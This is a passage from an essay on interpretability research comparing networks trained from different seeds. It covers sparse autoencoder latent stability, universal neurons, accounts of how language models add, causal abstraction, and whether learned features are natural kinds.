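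With some seeds, the model settled on neither rule, and its accuracy on the unfamiliar questions kept swinging up and down while its accuracy on the familiar ones stayed steady. In the experiments with mixed data, every run that settled ended at either 0 or 100 per cent accuracy on the unfamiliar questions. But training can also settle without the model learning a general rule. When the copied sentences had fewer than 5 different grammatical structures, training was stable, but the models applied the hierarchical rule only to structures they had already seen. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, the models reliably settled on the hierarchical rule.

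In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained models on the same task for twice as long, using 80 seeds. Most three-layer models scored around 70 per cent on the unfamiliar questions, so they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero. The larger models were individually more systematic but differed more from one another. The same two clusters appeared when they measured loss instead of accuracy, so the split does not come merely from marking each answer right or wrong.

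The same study found clusters in two other tasks, but these separate successful models from failed ones rather than different working solutions. In the first task, small transformers learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and only some seeds produced models that could also add 40-digit numbers. The proportion of successful seeds rose gradually with model size. Someone who trains only one model at each size could therefore see a sudden jump in ability that is partly due to luck.

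The second task used Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained models that would have been too expensive to train repeatedly from scratch. Zhao and colleagues replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then continued training on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, the 80 smaller models split into two groups. One scored near zero because it did not answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. These models shared most of their starting weights, so the split is weak evidence about models trained from scratch.

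The grammar models come closest to meeting the conditions of the argument from divergence. They score exactly the same on the ambiguous questions, and those that settle on a rule apply it consistently, whereas the BERT models relied on their shortcut to varying degrees. But the grammar models differ in how well they form English questions in general. Both studies also infer the rules from the models' answers, so they don't show whether two models that follow the same rule share a circuit.

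### Fifty models trained on ordinary text

The grammar models had a vocabulary of only 72 words, and their training questions were ambiguous by design. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compares language models trained on ordinary English text, with ten seeds for each of five sizes between 14 and 410 million parameters. Models of the same size had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, except for two of the largest models, whose loss had jumped suddenly during training.

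The models agreed less on individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was about 0.5 by the end of training. For questions with four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means two models give the same answer 62.5 per cent of the time. Different features could cause this disagreement, but so could guessing, since these small models did no better than chance on several of the tests.

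The study also concludes that the models' internal representations remain similar across seeds. Its evidence comes from probes, simple classifiers that predict properties such as part of speech or the topic of a text from a model's activations. On seven such tasks, the probes' performance changed in a similar way during training for every seed. The models therefore seem to hold similar amounts of linguistic information, but a probe can recover the same information from quite different features.

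*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied the same five sizes, also with ten seeds each. It found that some abilities appear abruptly and at random during training, when a model learns the attention pattern they depend on. But Trott found that heads attending to the previous token appear at nearly the same time in almost every run. The seed may have little effect on when basic components form but more on when a model acquires particular skills.

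### Neurons that recur across seeds

Comparing the neurons of separately trained models is a more direct test. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) did this for five models trained from different seeds, all versions of GPT-2 medium, an early OpenAI language model. They ran the models on 100 million tokens of text and, as Li and colleagues had done for image networks, matched each neuron in one model with its most strongly correlated neuron in each other model. They then subtracted the correlation that the same search finds after the other model's neurons are randomly mixed together. If the average difference exceeded 0.5, they called the neuron universal.

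Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3 per cent. The share was similar for Pythia-160M and 4.2 per cent for GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary, so these percentages mean little on their own. Most of the neurons that passed had a clear interpretation. Some respond to a single letter and to words that begin with it, and the researchers found such neurons for 18 of the 26 letters. Others respond when the previous token contains a comma, or to medical text. Universal neurons typically fire rarely but strongly, as expected if each represents one specific property.

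*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that universal neurons appear early and that more than 80 per cent remain universal at later stages. Although these neurons are few, removing them significantly increased the models' loss.

Gurnee and colleagues also found that in all five copies of GPT-2 medium, neurons that raise the logits of a related group of tokens, such as years, become more common after the halfway point of the network. At the very end, neurons that lower such logits outnumber them. The kinds of neuron and their approximate depth are therefore much more predictable across copies than the individual neurons are.

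Two models can represent the same feature with different combinations of neurons, as the rotated feature directions in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* suggest. The low share of universal neurons therefore does not mean that 99 per cent of the features differ. To compare features represented this way, researchers first have to find the combinations of neurons that represent them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

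The usual tool for finding these combinations is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on the activations of a language model. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list of numbers z₁, z₂, … , z_m, most of which are zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild h as a weighted sum of fixed directions, plus a constant b:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m.

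Training reduces the reconstruction error and keeps the number of non-zero values small. Researchers hope that each direction d corresponds to one feature of the model, such as "this text is about medicine". They often call the directions features, but the directions are only candidate features found by the autoencoder, and the technical term is latents.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether the candidate features an autoencoder finds depend on its own seed. They trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on activations from one layer of Pythia-160M. Both saw the same text in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. They then paired each latent of one autoencoder with a latent of the other to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights.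 A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared. For a larger autoencoder trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Even among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of each one's latents appeared in none of the others. Many of the unshared latents had clear interpretations, so a plausible description of a latent doesn't guarantee that a second run would find it.

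These differences cannot come from the language model, because the autoencoders were all trained on the same one. If autoencoders trained on two language models shared 40 per cent of their latents, that would not show that the models differ, since two autoencoders trained on a single model may share no more. Only an overlap below this single-model baseline could count as evidence that the models have different features. Researchers would also have to align the two models' activation spaces first, or compare when latents are active on the same text, because the same direction does not have the same meaning in separately trained models.

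### Why autoencoders disagree

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a geometrical explanation for why some features vary with the seed in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They generated artificial activations from 100 known features in a space of 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but their latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs. Many sets of directions can describe points in a plane about equally well, and the seed determines which set the autoencoder finds.

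They then trained 96 autoencoders on activations from one layer of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. About 52 per cent of latents were stable, meaning they had a close match in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, with a match in at most 5 per cent. Removing stable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial patterns such as word fragments.

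These unstable latents did not recur individually, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space in every run. Some overlap would occur by chance, because the region's effective dimension is about 60 per cent of that of the whole space. But a classifier trained to recognise unstable latents in one run did nearly as well in another, which suggests that the region itself is reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues say that this mechanism may not explain every unstable latent.

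The overlap also depends on the type of autoencoder. The 96 autoencoders used TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest values and sets the rest to zero. In an older design, which uses ReLU and penalises large values, 81 per cent of latents were stable and almost none were unstable. However, it explained only 83 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 89 per cent for TopK at similar sparsity. Greater overlap between autoencoders therefore does not prove that they describe the model better. They may even share the same error. For example, if two features always occur together, an autoencoder can represent them with a single latent, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate them.

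When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million tokens to 10 billion, the unstable share fell but levelled off at about 8 per cent. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder trained on Gemma-2-2B, the share of closely matching latents rose from 2 per cent with 5 million tokens to 29 per cent with 50 million. The autoencoders trained on less data reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million tokens. This experiment varied the amount of data, not the seed, but it confirms that autoencoders can reconstruct activations well without finding the same latents.

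At the low end, *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that fewer than 4 per cent of latents matched between seeds. All the autoencoder studies in the table below used a similarity threshold of 0.7, but their other criteria differed.

| Study | Language model | What differed | Share that recurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | GPT-2 medium | Seed of the language model | 1.3% of neurons |
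| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | Seed of the autoencoder | 42% of latents |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | Seed of the autoencoder | 30% of latents |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, TopK | GPT-2 | Seed of the autoencoder | 52%, in nearly all runs |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, ReLU | GPT-2 | Seed of the autoencoder | 81%, in nearly all runs |
| *How Pruning Reshapes Features* | Several, including Gemma 3 | Seed of the autoencoder | 1.1–3.9% of latents |

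Because the range is this wide for autoencoders that each describe a single model, no one figure can measure the degree of universality in language models. Two findings still suggest that the shared part is real. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, so these latents seem to reflect something the model learned. Ghosh and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Lan and colleagues, which found that the spaces spanned by latents are similar even in different language models.

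### Two accounts of addition

Arithmetic allows a comparison with the small networks, because language models learn to add without anyone designing them for it. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the activations for a number a fit a combination of a straight line and four circles:

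a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The period T of a circle is the number of steps that leads back to the same point. A line and a circle together make a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole structure a generalised helix. For 27 + 58, the circle of period 10 places 27 at 252 degrees and 58 at 288. These add up to 540 degrees, or 180 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of every number that ends in 5. The circle of period 2 shows that the answer is odd. The circle of period 100 gives 85, but 185 has the same position on it, so the straight line is needed to separate the two.

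To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its activations for that number with those the helix predicts for the right one. At the most effective layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21. Inserting the real activations raised it by 8.34, and inserting those predicted by a polynomial with as many terms as the helix raised it by 3.09. They propose that GPT-J adds by the clock algorithm. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring together the helices for a and b, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into an answer.

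Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had come to a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They found that about 200 neurons in each of the later layers of Llama 3 8B are enough to solve most arithmetic problems, and that each neuron follows a simple rule. For example, one neuron responds when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. The correct answer ends up with the highest logit because many neurons each add a small amount to it. They call this a bag of heuristics.

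Their automatic test matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to a recognisable rule. Disabling all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the relevant problems by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and affected other problems less. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero at every stage of training they examined. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) later found that the rules in three Llama 3 models stay largely the same whether a problem appears in symbols, words or code, though less so for division.

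Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so their disagreement isn't evidence that different models add differently. Their accounts also overlap. A neuron that responds to even answers could be reading the circle of period 2, and one that responds to answers between 150 and 180 could be reading the line together with the largest circle. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such circles but consider them only part of the mechanism. The groups disagree mainly about whether the model first builds a representation of the sum, which later neurons read, or neurons contribute to the answer independently.

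An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by replacing the helix for a + b with the helix for another number partway through the calculation. If the heuristic neurons in later layers then respond as though the sum had changed, they take the helix as input, and the two accounts describe one mechanism at different levels. If some neurons still support the original answer, and disabling them reduces accuracy even when the helix is intact, the model uses both mechanisms. Disabling neurons alone would not distinguish the possibilities, because accuracy would drop in either case.

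*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) provides part of this evidence for Llama. It trained probes to find the circles used in addition, then changed the model's position on those circles during other tasks involving cyclic concepts, and the answers changed accordingly. A small set of neurons, grouped by period, carried out the addition. This favours a single mechanism, in which the heuristic neurons read the circles, but does not rule out other neurons that work independently. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the clock may be one of several methods a model combines, and the helix for a + b had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) likewise concludes that heuristics and exact calculation may coexist in one model, though its evidence concerns comparing quantities.

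### How far the small-network results carry over

The circles carry over well from the small networks to language models, but the seed probably does not play the same role. For a prime modulus, renumbering can turn any frequency into any other, so the seed has to determine which ones a network uses. Decimal notation favors particular periods, because periods of 2, 5 and 10 determine the last digit of a sum. If separately trained language models all use these periods, they are closer to strong universality in this respect than the small networks are. The evidence for this is limited. Kantamneni and Tegmark identified the periods in GPT-J, chose the fourth, 100, partly because numbers are written in base 10, and fitted the same four to the other models. Models that split numbers into single digits must also need further steps.

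So far, the distinction between the clock and pizza algorithms does not carry over to language models. The algorithms differ only in how the network gets from the inputs' circles to the answer's circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate that step, so the language models they describe as using the clock algorithm might be averaging points, as the pizza algorithm does.

These language models also differ in accuracy. On the 10,000 sums, GPT-J scored 80.5 per cent, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0, so a difference in how they add could reflect a difference in skill. A fair test would use several models of a single design that adds well, trained from different seeds. The largest PolyPythias models have only 410 million parameters, and the ten seven-billion-parameter models that Madaan and colleagues trained from different seeds in 2024 were not public when van der Wal and colleagues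 wrote.

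## When two networks count as running the same algorithm

The cases so far vary in what researchers changed and in how the resulting networks differed. Some networks gave different answers to unfamiliar questions, some seemed to follow different procedures, and some followed the same procedure with different features.

| Case | What varied | What differed | Where performance was equal | Did later work remove the difference? |
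|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock and pizza networks | Architecture (type of attention) and width | Algorithm | Held-out sums modulo 59 | Mostly: both average points, but their logits still follow different patterns |
| Frequencies in modular addition | Seed | Choice of features | Held-out sums modulo 113 | Partly: renumbering turns any one frequency into any other, but not every set into every other |
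| Representations in S5 networks | Seed and architecture | Choice of features | Held-out pairs of permutations | No |
| Matrices and cosets in S5 networks | Only the researchers' explanation | Description of the algorithm | Held-out pairs of permutations | Mostly: ρ-sets connect the two descriptions |
| S5 networks with and without complete ρ-set circuits | Seed | Implementation | Pairs of permutations, by accuracy but not by loss | No |
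| Fine-tuned BERT models | Fine-tuning seed | Behaviour off the test set | MNLI sentence pairs | No, but the models form a range more than two types |
| Small grammar models | Seed | Behaviour off the test set | Questions that fit both rules | No |
| Language models trained on ordinary text | Seed | Individual answers and neurons | Multiple-choice tests, approximately | Partly: in some small models, feature directions match after a rotation |

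In these cases, changing only the seed never clearly produced networks that agreed on every input but used different algorithms. The S5 networks that depart from the ρ-set account come closest. The table lists their difference under implementation, but it would belong under algorithm if an algorithm includes how neurons divide the work. Whether clock and pizza count as different algorithms also depends on how much detail an algorithm includes.

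### Marr's levels

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed describing any system that processes information at three levels: what it computes, the procedure and representations it uses, and the hardware it runs on. If a child and a supermarket till both add numbers from right to left and carry the tens, they compute the same sums by the same procedure in different hardware. A till that works in binary computes the same sums with a different representation.

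The BERT models differ in what they compute, since they label some pairs of English sentences differently. Two networks that correctly answer every sum modulo 113 compute the same thing, so they can differ only in their procedure or in how they implement it. For a trained network, the lowest level of interest is usually its neurons and weights, not the chips it runs on.

Marr's middle level covers a wide range of detail. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives the example of stochastic gradient descent, the usual family of methods for training neural networks. Adam is a member of that family with its own rule for updating the weights, and any program that uses Adam also needs a particular learning rate. Two programs that run Adam at different learning rates therefore follow the same procedure unless the description includes the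 learning rate. Likewise, two clock networks with different frequencies follow the same procedure unless the description includes the frequencies.

### Why "same algorithm" has no agreed definition

In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue that no precise definition can capture what people mean by "the same algorithm". They were responding to the logician Richard Shore, who had asked for a relation that holds between two programs when they express the same algorithm, not merely when they compute the same function.

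One of their examples is the way Blass puts exam papers in alphabetical order. Insertion sort slides the papers, one at a time, into their places in a sorted stack. Mergesort repeatedly merges small sorted stacks into larger ones. For 1,024 papers in random order, insertion sort needs about 260,000 comparisons and mergesort about 9,000, which is a good reason to call them different algorithms. Blass combines the two by dealing the papers into piles of about three to six, sorting each pile by insertion, and then merging the piles.

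Making the piles slightly larger hardly seems to change the method. But with piles of one paper the method is pure mergesort, and with a single pile it is pure insertion sort, so a chain of trivial changes connects the two. Under a precise definition, sameness has to be transitive, meaning that if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. So either insertion sort and mergesort are the same algorithm, or there is some pile size at which a trivial change creates a new one.

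In modular addition, a similar chain connects the disc and the torus, because the mismatch between a neuron's two phases can be arbitrarily small.

Blass and colleagues also argue that whether two algorithms count as the same depends on what they are for. Euclid found the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated subtraction, while modern textbooks usually use division. For 100 and 6, division finds the answer, 2, in three steps, and subtraction needs 18. A mathematician who wants the idea for a proof will call both Euclid's algorithm, but an engineer who has to run one on a slow processor may need to distinguish them.

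Some computer scientists have still proposed precise definitions. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, which are records of the steps in a computation, so two programs with different text can express the same algorithm. But any such definition must specify what counts as a step. The two versions of Euclid's algorithm differ if a division is one step. Blass and colleagues point out that the difference can disappear if a machine divides by repeated subtraction and each subtraction is a step.

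### Causal abstraction as a test

Interpretability researchers need a criterion that they can apply in experiments, and many use causal abstraction. On this criterion, an algorithm describes a network if a researcher can match its variables to parts of the network so that intervening on either has matching effects. As an equation, the requirement is

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here L_i is the network after an intervention i, and Run gives the values that its computation produces. H is the algorithm, τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω does the same for interventions. The equation must hold for every intervention that ω covers.

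In a standard example, a network sees four symbols and must decide whether the first pair and the second pair show the same relation. The answer is yes for AABB, where the symbols within each pair match, and for ABCD, where they differ within each pair. It is no for AABC, where only the first pair matches. One algorithm calculates P, whether the first pair matches, and Q, whether the second pair matches, and answers yes if P and Q agree.

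To test whether a network runs this algorithm, a researcher runs it on CDEE, for which P is false, records the activations matched to P, and inserts them into a run on AABB. In the algorithm, P is now false and Q is still true, so the network should change its answer from yes to no. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted result.

Geiger and colleagues describe a hand-built network in which two neurons together correspond to P. One outputs ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and the other outputs ReLU(x₂ − x₁), so their outputs are equal exactly when the first two inputs are equal. In trained networks, variables rarely correspond so neatly to particular neurons. In an earlier experiment with a network trained on this task, Geiger and other researchers could not match the variables to sets of neurons until they rotated the space of a layer's activations.

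A method called distributed alignment search finds these rotations automatically. It trains only the rotation, leaving the network unchanged, until swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts. The version in *Arithmetic in the Wild* keeps the map linear and confines each variable to a small number of directions.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where a network represents each of the algorithm's variables. A stricter criterion, constructive abstraction, requires the network's variables to be divided into separate blocks, one for each variable of the algorithm and one for any left over.

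### When every algorithm fits every network

The definition of causal abstraction does not limit the map to rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without some limit on the map, and under five conditions, any algorithm that solves a task passes the test for any network that solves it.

1. The possible inputs form a countable set, as sentences and digital images do.
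2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. Every layer has activations that lead to each possible answer.
4. The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The reason is roughly that each layer's activations identify the input, so a complicated enough map can look up the values the algorithm's variables would have for that input and relabel the activations to match. When a researcher changes one of those variables, the map translates the result back into activations that produce the answer the algorithm would give.

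Geiger and colleagues illustrate this kind of match with a small circuit that uses two variables to do the four-symbol task. R records whether the first two symbols are the same, and S is the final answer, which the circuit computes from all four inputs in one step. The output copies S, so R has no effect on it.

Still, a researcher can match P to R, and Q to whether R and S agree, and get the correct values for every input. But to imitate a change in P, the researcher must fix R's value and also rewrite the rule for S. If the test allows this rewriting, the circuit counts as running the two-step algorithm, even though it has no separate variable for Q and doesn't use R.

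Sutter and colleagues used a reversible neural network as the map and found matches even in networks that could not do the task. On the task with two pairs, a network with random weights reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80 per cent.

They also tested sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order both times. It perfectly fitted Pythia models with random weights, at every size from 31 to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to do the task only around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map nevertheless produced a nearly perfect match at every stage, so the map must have been doing much of the computation.

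A linear map came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. For an algorithm that begins by copying the first input, the match stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their maps. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but training may not find it.

If two networks solve a task by different procedures and both meet the five conditions, an unrestricted test will match each network to both procedures. The theorem does not cover modular addition networks that add their embeddings, because 8 + 6 and 6 + 8 produce the same activations. It would probably cover them if the two orders counted as one input.

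### Restrictions on the map

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a version of this problem decades ago. They argued that if a physical system implements a computation whenever some mapping links the system's states to the computation's states, then almost any system implements almost any computation. David Chalmers replied that the parts of the system must also have the right causal relations to one another. Geiger and colleagues regard the new theorem as a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument, because it applies even when the mapping has to respect causal relations.

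The simplest restriction is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues recommend this where there is reason to think the network encodes the relevant variables linearly. One reason to expect linear encoding is that neurons take weighted sums of their inputs, so they can easily use information in this form. But some small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, store sequences in a way that no linear map captures. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the language model did, so part of their score may come from the maps rather than the model.

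When it is doubtful that a network encodes information linearly, a researcher can weigh the accuracy of a match against the complexity of the map. If the map is simple, an accurate match is less likely to come from the map itself. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to make this trade-off, and an earlier debate about probes did not produce one.

It also helps to test the map on inputs that weren't used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. The map had learned something specific to the training names rather than a general way to read the variable from the model.

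Geiger and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the theorem. They accept that a contrived match is a genuine implementation, since a researcher can learn from it exactly how to control the network, but they deny that it explains much.

In their example, a child has solved the two-pair task using shapes and faces. If the child works out P and Q separately, the child should also manage pairs of arrows after learning to tell up from down. A match contrived to fit the shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this. Both papers require a useful description to hold for new inputs, so they disagree mainly about what "implements" should mean.

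### Descriptions that are too coarse or too fine

The same difficulty arises when researchers compare two networks directly. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, prove that if every level of description is allowed, two networks share an algorithm whenever they give the same outputs, because each can be described as a single step from input to output. If the description is instead the whole circuit, and there is only one permitted way to match it, another network fits only if it has the same weights.

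Arguments about the small networks come close to both extremes of detail. The description "solve parts of the problem and add up the results" fits all three explanations of the S5 networks, while a full list of weights separates networks that differ only in the order of their neurons. A claim that two networks run the same algorithm, or different ones, therefore means little until its author specifies the level of detail.

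The dispute over clock and pizza is partly about the level at which to compare networks. Zhong and colleagues compare logits, *On the geometry and topology of representations* compares the neurons' inputs, and the abstract algorithm of McCracken and colleagues is more general than either. They can therefore reach different conclusions about whether Model A and Model B match without contradicting each other.

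Sun and Toneva propose fixing a level and then comparing whole families of networks. Two descriptions count as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. In practice, they test whether the similarity of internal representations, after a linear transformation, reveals which family a network belongs to. The score is near 1 if the families can't be told apart this way and near 0 if they always can.

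They tried this on a task with a known answer, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for it, four that sort the list before checking it and two that look for duplicates by counting. They trained 100 transformers of various sizes to follow each program, all at least 96 per cent accurate. Pairs of networks that followed the same program scored high. Pairs that followed different sorting programs scored 0.43 on average, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01.

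These scores suggest that sameness comes in degrees, which suits the example of the exam papers better than a simple yes or no. But Sun and Toneva knew in advance which program each of those networks followed. They also applied the test to GPT-2 and Pythia, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Scores averaged 0.92 and 0.73 within the two families and 0.13 between them, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits. However, Sun and Toneva needed those findings to identify which components the test could safely alter, so the test cannot yet replace tracing a circuit.

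### What makes one level better than another

Williams and colleagues reject the idea that a network has one true decomposition. They recommend judging a description by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, given what the researcher wants to know. The right level of description therefore depends on the researcher's purpose, but the choice is not arbitrary, because descriptions at different levels lead to different predictions, some of which fail.

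For instance, the distinction between clock and pizza helps predict which sums a network will get wrong after a researcher removes all but one circle, but not how many circles a network will need as the modulus grows.

Errors can also show that a description is too coarse. The coset description does not distinguish between Wu and colleagues' S5 networks, so it leaves out the structural difference associated with higher losses in some of them.

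Other distinctions are too fine to be useful. For a prime modulus, the value of any single frequency depends only on how the inputs are numbered. A description that records only how a network's frequencies relate to one another would keep everything about them that affects the margin.

For language, behaviour on new inputs is often the most useful test. The grammar models all form questions correctly on familiar examples, so predicting a model's answers to unfamiliar ones requires knowing which rule it follows.

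Some direct evidence suggests that causal descriptions help with such predictions. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a language model would answer correctly on tasks that included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. One of their methods checks whether the key variables of a known mechanism are present in the model's activations, and the other predicts from the values of those variables. On out-of-distribution inputs, both outperformed methods that used features chosen without regard to their causal role.

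According to Geiger and colleagues, these experiments used only linear maps, so that restriction did not prevent useful predictions. One task was to decide whether a price lies between two others, and a new input might give the price in Turkish lira. Each prediction was about the behaviour of a single model. The corresponding test for two models would be whether a mechanism found in one can be used to predict which new questions the other gets wrong.

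Once a network answers every modular addition problem correctly, there are no new inputs to test it on. Researchers can still intervene on the network. They could also train it further, since Geiger and colleagues hold that a good explanation should predict, among other things, how a network behaves after more training. For example, researchers could change the answers to some of the sums and retrain a clock network and a pizza network on the new table. If the two networks made different mistakes while learning it, the distinction between clock and pizza would be useful even though their original answers were identical.

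## Whether several solutions are compatible with natural kinds

Suppose that two networks really do use different features and perform equally well. It still takes another step to conclude that those features are not natural kinds. The argument from divergence takes this step by assuming that a natural kind would appear in every network that solves the task equally well, but few accounts of natural kinds imply this. There are at least four ways to interpret networks that differ:

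- Multiplicity refutes the natural-kind reading, because accidents of training determine whether a feature appears.
- There are several natural kinds, just as carbon forms both diamond and graphite.
- There is one natural kind, at a more abstract level than the features that differ.
- Features are descriptions that suit a researcher's aims, so it is a mistake to ask whether they are natural kinds.

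Most of the researchers who trained these networks did not discuss natural kinds, so their conclusions at best come close to one of these positions.

### Features that depend on accidents of training

The case against natural kinds is that some features vary with the seed. A feature that recurs in many networks may reflect structure in the world, which is the reason to suspect a natural kind. But if it appears with one seed and not another, neither the task nor the world can explain the difference, because both networks had the same task and data. Some S5 networks learned the standard representation, while others learned standard-sign. Natural kinds are supposed to support inferences, but anyone who found one of these representations in a single network and expected it in the next would often be wrong.

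None of the experimenters drew this conclusion. Chughtai and colleagues came closest when they argued that analysing one network is not enough to understand others, but they still hoped for a periodic table of features.

The argument conflates predicting how members of a kind behave with predicting where they occur. A natural kind supports inferences from one of its members to another. Knowing how one piece of gold behaves helps to predict how the next piece will behave, but not whether the next rock contains gold. Similarly, if two S5 networks have complete circuits for the standard representation, a researcher who has analysed one can expect to find sets of five vectors and at least 25 neurons in the other. This prediction can be reliable even if the seed determines which networks learn the standard representation.

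Essentialism, one of the most demanding accounts of natural kinds, is compatible with this reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on natural kinds, essentialists hold that each kind has an essence, a property or set of properties that all and only its members have. The essence of gold is having 79 protons in the nucleus, however common or rare gold is. An individual may even change kind. A neptunium-239 nucleus becomes plutonium when one of its neutrons turns into a proton and the nucleus emits an electron, though it is arguably still the same nucleus. Zhong and colleagues watched a pizza-like pattern fade from one network during training. That network may have changed kind too, which would not cast doubt on either kind.

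Gradual differences are a bigger problem for essentialists. Some, including the philosopher Brian Ellis, hold that there can be no smooth transition between two natural kinds. No atom lies between chlorine, with 17 protons, and argon, with 18. The irreducible representations of S5 meet this condition, since none is halfway between standard and standard-sign. Disc and torus networks do not, because the mismatch between a neuron's two phases can be any size. The BERT models also fail it, because they differ by degrees in how much they rely on shared words. By Ellis's standard, these networks fail to form natural kinds because there are no sharp boundaries between them, not because training has more than one outcome.

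### Several kinds, like diamond and graphite

Each carbon atom bonds to four neighbours in diamond and three in graphite, and pressure and temperature largely determine which form appears. Diamond is a real kind of material even though carbon also forms graphite, since the hardness of one diamond is a good guide to the hardness of the next. If training has several attractors, each type of solution could be a kind in the same way. The periodic table that Chughtai and colleagues hoped for comes close to this view.

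The comparison works well for architectures, because constant attention favours one pattern of logits and ordinary attention another. It works less well for seeds, because different seeds can lead to different results under the same conditions. Sodium chlorate is a closer match for seeds, since the same solution can grow left-handed or right-handed crystals by chance. The two forms are mirror images, much as any two frequencies are renumbered versions of each other when the modulus is prime. The S5 networks are a better case for separate kinds, because no relabelling turns the standard representation into standard-sign.

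In Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia also describes, a kind is a family of properties that occur together because some mechanism makes deviations unlikely to last. Boyd's main example is biological species. Animals that rely on camouflage tend to share a colour, because predators catch the ones that stand out. Kinds don't need essences in this account, so no single property has to be present in every member, and the boundaries of a kind can be vague.

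In the modular addition networks that He and colleagues studied, each neuron usually ends up with a single frequency and matching phases, because the leading frequency outgrows the others while training reduces any misalignment. The seed affects which frequency dominates, but the mechanism is the same whichever one does. On Boyd's account, this type of neuron is therefore a good candidate for a kind, and its frequency is a variation within the kind. A few neurons with mixed frequencies would not change this, just as a few mutants do not stop a species from being a kind.

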